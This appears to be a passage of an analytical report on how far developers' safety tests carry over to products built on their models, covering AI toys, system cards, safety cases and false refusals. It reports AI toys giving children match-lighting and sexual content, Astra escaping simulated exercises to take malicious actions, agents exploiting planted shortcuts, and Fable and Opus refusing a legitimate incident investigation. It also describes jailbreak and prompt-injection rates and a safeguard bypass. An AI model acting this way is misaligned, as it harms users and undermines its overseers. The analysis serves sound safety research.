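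Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, which became one of the best-known parts of the story. The bear was running on Mistral Large, a model from another developer, when it gave them. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) lists advice on finding and lighting matches, along with the sexual talk, in its account of OpenAI's response, but the lighting instructions did not come from OpenAI's model. Kumma gave unsuitable answers on two developers' models, which suggests that FoloToy had added little protection of its own. Murray and colleagues note that FoloToy, unlike some of the other companies, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

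The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, with the user's age set to five, suggested looking for matches in a kitchen drawer or near the fireplace, but otherwise mostly referred the child to a grown-up. Curio doesn't disclose which model its rocket uses, but it names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so the rocket may run on an OpenAI model too. If so, two customers of one developer sold toys with very different levels of protection. The difference could also come from the toys using different models.

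PIRG did not report how many times it asked each question, and it did not run the same questions through ChatGPT or the plain API. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate P reliably, or F at all. They also don't show whether the model, FoloToy's instructions or the lack of a filter was to blame. Running the questions through the API with no instructions would have narrowed this down.

Even with such a run, a toy is harder to compare with the developer's own product than the note-taking software is, because ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. OpenAI told PIRG that it prohibits them from using its services. The developer protects a five-year-old mainly by excluding her, and a toy built on the same model removes that protection. Nobody would count it as a failure if ChatGPT told an adult how to light a match. A tester could pose as a small child in ChatGPT to get a figure for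 F, but that figure would measure how the app responds to users OpenAI prohibits.

When PIRG asked OpenAI about companies that use its models in children's products, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe". It added that it offers tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Deployers may leave off the filter for everyday content, and a model on the API cannot tell that a child is listening unless the deployer's instructions or the conversation make it clear. Monitoring for sexual content might therefore have treated Kumma's conversations as an adult's.

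OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report. It told Fox Business (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*) that its policies prohibit any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise people under 18, and that these rules apply to every developer on its API. The suspension shows that OpenAI could act quickly against a customer. It also suggests that OpenAI had either not noticed the problem or not acted on it before a consumer group bought and tested the bear.

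FoloToy stopped selling Kumma for a time. PIRG said the company changed the toy after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025). *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that Kumma was on sale again by December and that PIRG found it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics.

In December PIRG tested another toy, a talking rabbit that a company called Alilo sold for children aged three and up. Alilo claimed that it ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Futurism reported that the rabbit, like Kumma, would define a sexual term when asked and introduced new sexual ideas unprompted. The same article says Kumma purportedly ran on the mini version when PIRG tested it, whereas Murray and colleagues name GPT-4o. The discrepancy would matter in a paired test, because the tester has to send the same requests to the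 same model. Larger companies have been more cautious. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, had announced a partnership with OpenAI earlier in 2025, but OPB reported that the first products from the partnership would not be for children under 13.

### Signing up as a toymaker

In March 2026 PIRG published a second study, on how easily a toymaker can get access to a model. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the researchers called themselves "PIRG AI Toy Inc." and applied for developer accounts. Most providers asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms.

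Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG tried five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated a child's teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking no more than 15 minutes on each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so Anthropic's question about minors didn't prevent PIRG from building the bear on its platform.

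The study tested how providers admit customers, which a paired test of answers would miss. A provider that knows a customer makes toys can apply stricter filters to that account or watch it more closely. If it never asks, it has to infer this from the account's traffic. Fifteen minutes also leaves little time to add safeguards. Still, building a simulated bear quickly doesn't show that it would answer badly, and Landymore's account gives no failure rates for the three.

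Written rules were stricter than the sign-up process. Google's terms for developers forbid products meant for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use its Gemini models. NBC News reports that more than two dozen toys are advertised as running on leading AI models. These are the sellers' claims, and a small toymaker has a reason to advertise a famous model even if its toy doesn't use one.

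FoloToy's claims about which model it uses are hard to check. In March, four months after the suspension, it still advertised OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, may have opened a new account under another name, or may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in which case OpenAI could not cut it off. An outsider who buys the bear can test its answers but can't tell which explanation is true, and so can't be sure which developer's safeguards they are testing.

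OpenAI replied to the March study much as it had before, saying that minors deserve strong protections, that it acts against developers who break its policies, and that it runs classifiers to help ensure its services are not used to harm minors. PIRG's RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, objected that companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own should not let anyone with a credit card build one from the same technology. Her objection applies whatever the failure rate. OpenAI's position would be easier to defend if toymakers had to show that their safeguards work before selling anything, but OpenAI did not ask PIRG for such evidence when it signed up.

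### What a few toys can show about other products

One bad conversation is enough to prove that a product can fail. If a toy talks to children about sex, many people would reasonably want it taken off the shelves before anyone measures how often it does so. One of the toy's failures also occurred under fairly ordinary conditions, when the researchers only asked where the knives were.

The sexual conversations are more disputable. Adults conducted them, and in the most graphic one a researcher raised several sexual topics and pressed the bear about them. Murray and colleagues concede that a child probably wouldn't ask in the same way, and call the answers they printed "simply a sample". The test arguably shows what a determined adult can get from the bear. But the bear also introduced explicit ideas unprompted, and a child who had come across one explicit word would not have needed much determination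 to hear more.

PIRG's report also covers lead in children's toys, which American law limits to 100 parts per million. If a laboratory finds more in one toy, the rest of the batch probably has the same fault, because the factory made them from the same material. Conversations vary much more, even with a single bear, so one conversation is weaker evidence about the next. Even if a tester asks the repaired Kumma about matches 20 times and gets no bad answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

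Tests of three toys provide very little evidence of how common the problem is. PIRG chose toys that cost less than $200 and included some of the biggest names, so they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one serious failure among three would be compatible with a failure rate of anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent across all AI toys. The tests provide even less evidence about the clinic's note-taking software, which has trained adults as users, a narrow task and a doctor who reads each draft. They do not indicate whether its pass-through would be higher or lower.

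A developer can measure whether customers' products are as safe as its own much more easily than a consumer group can, because it can see which accounts are active and which model each one uses. It could choose 50 children's products at random and send the same few hundred requests to each of them, to its own app and to the bare API. It would need a list of the customers who make such products. Cross told Landymore that she would at least want such a list if she ran an AI company, but of the five providers PIRG tried, only Anthropic had asked about this.

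## What a developer's evaluations tell its customers

Few firms will run a full paired test, so most will depend on what the developer publishes about its own tests. Developers usually publish this in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long and fairly candid example. OpenAI published it on 3 September and has since corrected some of the health results and added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

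OpenAI sometimes tested the model alone and sometimes tested it with the instructions, software and safeguards that OpenAI adds. The note-taking firm needs to know which applies to each result, because it gets only some of those additions when it buys the model.

### Results that carry over

OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on the model alone. One used a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of those meant to obtain high-risk biological help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent. The comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat earlier versions of GPT. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognise that half.

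The honesty tests are useful to API customers because OpenAI ran them without the standard prompt it includes in all its own products. That prompt is meant to stop the model from misleading users, for instance by claiming to have checked something it hasn't. The results therefore describe a customer's product that lacks such a prompt better than they describe ChatGPT. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra.

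A firm has to look up the exact model it plans to buy. If the note-taking firm wanted cheap drafts, it might choose GPT-6 Luna, the most cost-efficient of the three. Luna refused 73.8 per cent of the same biological jailbreaks, so about one in four got through, compared with one in 37 for Astra.

### Results that depend on OpenAI's settings

OpenAI ran one test both with and without its "confirmation policy", instructions that tell a model when to stop and ask the user. The models worked in simulated email, browsing and sales software, where vague requests and confusing permissions gave them chances to leak data or buy things without approval. The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes, such as leaks and unapproved purchases.

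| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A deployer that used GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would have had more than twice as many bad outcomes in this test, and about five times as many unauthorised transactions (38.0 per cent against 7.4). The policy matters much less with Astra, because OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions. A deployer can also write its own confirmation policy, if it knows that it needs one.

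Other settings are harder for customers to copy. OpenAI tested how Astra treats teenagers with its under-18 protections switched on, and it applies those protections to users it knows or predicts to be minors. A toymaker whose product gives no sign that the user is a child can't rely on the scores from that test.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using the software and instructions of Codex. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI warns that these results are more informative about its internal use than about use elsewhere, because the work differs. A bank might expect Astra to misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it shouldn't assume that the rate of flags would be the same in its own work.

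According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, Claude Opus 5 consistently scored better on safety with Claude.ai's instructions than through the API without them, and Anthropic recommends that API customers add comparable safeguards themselves.

### Why the tests miss what a clinic needs

If the note-taking software left an allergy out of one draft in 1,000, a clinic that writes 200 notes a day would get a dangerous draft about every five days. Frontier evaluations are not designed to detect harm on this scale. The scenarios OpenAI uses to plan its cyber safeguards include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. A model can meet that standard for release and still be too unreliable for the clinic.

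Developers also judge catastrophic risk partly by comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible argument about catastrophes, since a weaker model can probably do less damage, but a weaker model may well make more everyday errors, such as getting a medication dose wrong.

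Some of OpenAI's tests are more relevant to the clinic's concerns. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of work that clinicians might give a model, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. Both scores are adjusted for answer length. The test grades chat answers, which fail in different ways from a summary of a consultation, and its scores are not error rates. OpenAI's test of factual accuracy uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported mistakes, and OpenAI cautions that errors will be much more frequent there than in ordinary use.

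The same caution applies to most of the safety tests, because OpenAI built them around cases that its earlier models handled badly. Hard cases are good for measuring progress, so the firm can use the results to help decide whether to move from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but it can't use them to estimate how many bad drafts to expect from either.

Tests for dangerous abilities can also mislead customers about a model's usefulness. OpenAI doesn't want to underestimate how much a model could help someone make weapons, so it counts refusals as correct answers in its upper estimates. A biology company that used those scores to judge how useful the model is would expect too much of it.

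The firm then adds tools, instructions and data to the system that the developer tested. These additions can expose the system to attacks. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page. If the note-taking software began to process referral letters, an attacker could hide instructions in one.

VentureBeat reported that the success rate of such attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied with the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

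Newer models resist these attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts. Neither test covered the note-taking firm's letter reader, so the firm would have to test it separately.

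### A customer that tried to reuse a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined whether a customer could base its own safety case on a developer's. Their main aim was to develop a method for checking whether the people who approve an AI system understand it well enough to decide, which they tried on two scenarios.

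One scenario involved a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots worked next to people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wanted an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' code. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts who make the safety argument and the person who decides whether to use the agent. RobotCorp already had an accepted safety case for code written by humans, so the team looked only at the risks the agent might add. These were ordinary mistakes and scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues aims its users did not give it. The risk of physical harm had to be very low, and losses from faulty code had to stay below $10 million.

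Google DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5, arguing that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. RobotCorp could make little use of it. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume that staff and systems were overseeing the model, and a customer doesn't get Google's oversight along with the model. The claim also concerned only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Finally, DeepMind and later reviewers had both raised objections that remained unresolved.

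The team therefore wrote its own argument. It limited the agent to coding for product development, and added monitoring of the code and ways to shut down affected systems. It also changed the chief executive's decision from approving the agent to approving spending on further controls and evidence. Several serious objections remained unresolved, including that the agent might act faster than its overseers could respond. The team meant its safety claim to last three months, and a new version of Gemini would have to pass the checks again before it could add code.

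The trial is limited evidence about real companies. RobotCorp is imaginary, the researchers were testing their own method, and one of them had led the critical review of DeepMind's case. The trial doesn't show how much such an argument would cost a real firm or how well the firm's controls would work. But the mismatches of setting and scale follow from the scope of DeepMind's claim, and any customer that can't afford a billion-dollar loss would face them. DeepMind was writing about its own use of the model, so it can hardly be blamed for not covering RobotCorp's.

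Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently offer component safety cases. A component safety case argues that one part of a product is safe under stated conditions, and is written so that a buyer can use it in the safety argument for the whole product. Barrett and colleagues expect it to become harder to argue that the most capable models cannot do harm, and they know of no safety case arguing that a model is safe in every setting because it is aligned, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and show that these work, which few small software firms could do.

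### What a component safety case would contain

Suppliers in older industries already write documents of this kind, and Barrett and colleagues cite three standards as models. IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. The supplier of a compliant part provides a safety manual, which explains how the part can fail and how the buyer must install and use it.

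A supplier may design a brake controller before it knows which car will use it. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker must check that they hold for its own vehicle and deal with any that don't.

Under EN 50129, a standard for electronic railway signalling, a railway can reuse the evidence in a supplier's safety case. The supplier's argument holds only if the railway meets the application conditions that come with it, such as following a maintenance schedule.

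Barrett and colleagues want developers of language models to state the conditions of safe use, describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and publish capability tests that customers can use in their own arguments. Developers should specify the configuration for which those tests are valid. The table sketches such a document for the note-taking firm, with invented conditions and figures.

| Part | Example |
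|---|---|
| Configuration | One version of the model, on one API, at one reasoning setting, with a list of active classifiers |
| Claim | In notes on English consultations of up to 30 minutes, the model omits a stated allergy in fewer than 1 draft in 2,000 |
| Evidence | The number and type of transcripts, the grading rule, the margin of error, and results without the developer's own instructions |
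| Deployer's duties | A doctor checks each draft against the transcript, and the software cannot write to the patient's file |
| Known failures | Omissions become more common in longer consultations; hidden instructions in letters succeed at a stated rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts |
| Expiry | The claim lapses when the developer changes the model or its classifiers, and the developer gives notice of changes |

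OpenAI has published a comparison of models with and without the confirmation policy, which gives customers a condition of use and a measurement of what happens if they ignore it.

A language model is harder to document than a brake controller, because it accepts any text and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. A developer could not write a useful claim for every product, but it could probably write one for each of a few common jobs, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions. Firms with unusual products would then have to do more of the work themselves.

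OpenAI withholds parts of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the details might help attackers. It could share more with customers in confidence, but a weakness known to thousands of customers would not stay secret for long. This is a good reason to withhold details of jailbreaks, but not to withhold the rate at which a model misses allergies.

Developers may also worry that customers would sue them over a figure that turned out to be wrong. EU law already requires developers to give some documentation to firms that build on their models, but that documentation is much less specific than a claim that states a failure rate and the conditions under which it applies.

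### Whether safety is a property of the model

Some critics doubt that tests of a model can establish its safety. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), where Narayanan is a faculty associate, summarised their view as that this limits current safety efforts. Narayanan and Kapoor think the assumption that safety is a property of the model is so widespread that people rarely state it. They see it behind companies' spending on attacking their own models before release, and behind proposals to restrict open models or regulate models above some amount of training computation.

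The note-taking software fits their argument well. An invented diagnosis does no harm if the doctor deletes it, but may do a lot if she signs the draft without reading it. Misuse can also depend on context, since a pharmacist and a poisoner might ask the same question about a lethal dose. Barrett and colleagues also treat safety as a property of the whole system of people and technology, so they want developers to write documents that fit into a customer's larger argument.

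Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Weapons knowledge is probably the clearest case for intervening in the model. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on fixing virology experiments, and it answered 55.8 per cent correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. Every product built on Astra has this ability, even a note-taking app that will never need it, and a small software firm cannot assess the danger. Training the model to refuse requests for weapons knowledge protects all these products at once.

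To do harm with a model's knowledge, someone would still need a laboratory and the intention, and the developer can control who gets to use that knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both configurations have the dangerous ability, but access to it depends on the safeguards Anthropic adds.

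So each side seems right about different harms. The note-taking firm can rely heavily on the developer's tests for weapons knowledge, because the danger and most of the defences come from the developer. It can't rely as heavily on the developer's tests for wrong doses, which depend on the firm's software and the doctor's habits as well as the model.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the test's own infrastructure. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute then simulated similar exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise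 and took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's open-source software.

When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. This may be the card's most practical result for a firm that runs agents, because the firm can write the same kind of limit into its own instructions. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

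The institute also found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing from the API, and that up to 80 per cent were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A customer that planned to supervise its agents by checking these summaries would want to know this before signing a contract.

Independent tests can also reveal drawbacks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. In OpenAI's biology test, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose only from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different requests and OpenAI's covered the model without its other safeguards. A laboratory deciding whether to switch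 to Astra would probably learn more from SecureBio's figures, because its staff would use the model with the safeguards on.

Customers can conclude little from some outside evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

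An evaluator that tests several developers' models could also help customers choose between them. In Gray Swan's tests, 8.5 per cent of prompt injections succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts; The Decoder reported 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. A customer should check that Gray Swan used the same attacks on both models, and that the models had comparable safeguards, before concluding that Opus 5 resists prompt injection better.

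OpenAI published its evaluators' findings in its own card, so readers depend on OpenAI to summarise them fairly. It is somewhat reassuring that the card includes the AI Security Institute's unflattering result. Separate public reports, such as those expected under OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators, would let customers check the summaries. But the outside tests of Astra, much like OpenAI's own, concentrated on hacking, biology, deception and loss of control. The reports would help the clinic more if someone also paid an evaluator to test ordinary work. A hospital group or an insurer would have more reason than OpenAI to commission a test for missed allergies.

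## When safeguards block defenders, and who gets exemptions

SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused 4.7 per cent of harmless biology requests. Hardly anyone who uses a model is planning an attack, so even an accurate classifier will mostly stop people who meant no harm.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious ones and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented.

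| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 49,995 |
| Answered | 50 | 9,949,005 |

Of the 50,945 requests the classifier blocks, 950 are malicious, or 1.9 per cent. Blocking the 50 malicious requests it misses would hardly change that share, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by about ten thousand to one. Cutting the false-refusal rate to 0.05 per cent would raise the share to 16 per cent.

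The classifier may still be worth having. It blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one, so it does more good than harm if a correct block prevents more than 53 times the damage that a false refusal causes. Keeping someone from making a pathogen easily meets that threshold if the typical false refusal makes a student spend a minute rewording a request. The block may not meet it if the attacker can get the same thing from another model.

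The average also doesn't show how mistaken blocks are distributed among users. If security staff make 100,000 of the legitimate requests and receive 40,000 of the mistaken blocks, they lose 40 per cent of their requests, while everyone else loses one in a thousand. In practice, defenders are likely to receive a disproportionate share of the blocks, because they handle the same code and commands as attackers.

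### The rates developers publish

Developers measure false refusals by sending a model harmless requests and counting how many it refuses. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of less than one in a thousand for single harmless prompts. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of a newer model, reports far higher rates for difficult questions.

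| Model | What was counted | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Harmless single prompts (Anthropic) | 0.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra without its other safeguards | Harmless biology requests (OpenAI) | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on | Harmless biology requests (SecureBio) | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All sessions, including correct blocks (Anthropic) | Under 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |

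The session figure, which Forrester reported in June, can't be compared directly with the others, because a session contains several requests. If a classifier stops 0.5 per cent of requests at random, it will interrupt about 5 per cent of sessions of ten requests. Anthropic has also changed Fable's classifiers since then.

Vals AI, which benchmarks models, let Fable 5 pass refused questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, would have fallen from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. A general office user would barely have noticed the refusals, but a scientist might have found Fable close to useless without the older model.

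Some newer models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest false refusal rates among its recent models. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, although biology seems to be an exception. The distinction has been harder to draw in security work. On cyber-related tests in its coding product, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones.

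### Sending requests to an older model

Many security tasks are "dual use", meaning they help both attackers and defenders. In July 2026, Anthropic published a guide that sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
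| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably a false refusal |

Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to block much of the low-risk category, including requests that are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic made a similar choice in biology, and wrote that it knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic.

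When a safeguard blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers it instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. It tells people who do routine security work to expect "high fallback rates". Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically and notify the user, but on the API the deployer has to set up the switch. If a consultation about a poisoning triggered the toxicology classifier, the doctor using the note-taking software would get no draft unless the software firm had set up the switch.

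Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its rate of false refusals is higher in cybersecurity than in biology. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those in biology, and says these categories have its lowest rates of false refusals. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity.

The newer Opus models have narrower restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 may hand requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to another model, but will scan source code for flaws themselves. A hospital's security team could therefore use Opus 5 to check software that the hospital wrote. If the team had only the compiled version of a supplier's program, it might have to use Opus 4.8 instead.

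### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic's margin widened further after the US government intervened. Three days after releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June, the company received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

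The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a codebase and fix any flaws, which is what a defender would ask.

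Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are sound, the order prevented very little harm, since an attacker could have used any of the eight. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its models back on sale, and the government did not publish a case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's results.

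The order hurt customers whether or not it made anyone safer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, with the other cloud platforms to follow. For nearly three weeks, a company whose product ran only on Fable could not offer it, while one with a second model ready lost much less. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

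Before Fable's return, Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The episode gave developers an incentive to make models refuse too much, because the government had taken a model off the market over a safeguard that let something through, and no authority does the same over excessive refusals. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

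### How Hugging Face investigated its intruder

Less than two weeks after Fable's return, Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent, later traced to OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The company wanted AI agents to review them all, reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

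Hugging Face first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, along with traces of the channels the intruder had used to control its tools. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

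The first disclosure did not name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's longer account named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

Log analysis and incident response are both in Anthropic's benign category, so by its own definition these were false refusals. They may have happened because the classifiers check everything the model processes, including files, so a log full of attack commands can trigger a block even when the question about it is harmless. Hugging Face could not get around such a block by rewording its question, because the attack commands were in the evidence it needed to analyze.

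The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team said the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an attack, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan for blocked requests.

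That advice is easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most victims. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) gives the model's size as about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, and running the model would require more. Hugging Face hosts AI models as its business, but a hospital whose network is under attack probably has neither the hardware nor the staff to run it.

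On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack and said that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. This access may help Hugging Face in a future incident, but it came eight days after the attack ended, when Hugging Face was already using the open-weight model for the work. It also could not have unblocked Opus or Fable, because OpenAI's exemptions don't apply to Anthropic's models. A company that uses several developers' models has to pass each developer's vetting separately.

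The case shows that safeguards can block a defender during an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how much damage they do, because Hugging Face finished its investigation and did not say how long the refusals had delayed it. Other practitioners report the same problem. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told SC Media, a security trade publication, that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models' safeguards increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploits.

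### Dropping safeguards or grading access

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, whose business is built on open models, drew a stronger conclusion. He argued in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that attackers ignore safeguards and that defenders need the same capabilities without having to ask permission. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily.

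Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London who has less at stake, made the same argument to the broadcaster CNA. He said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage that will grow as open models improve.

CNA also quoted Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, who agreed that the safeguards were creating an opening for competitors but did not want companies to remove them. He proposed giving different users different levels of access instead of applying the same refusals to everyone. In recent breaches, attackers have gotten help from models by claiming to do defensive work, so a developer can't rely on a user's claim to be a defender, but it can check who the user is.

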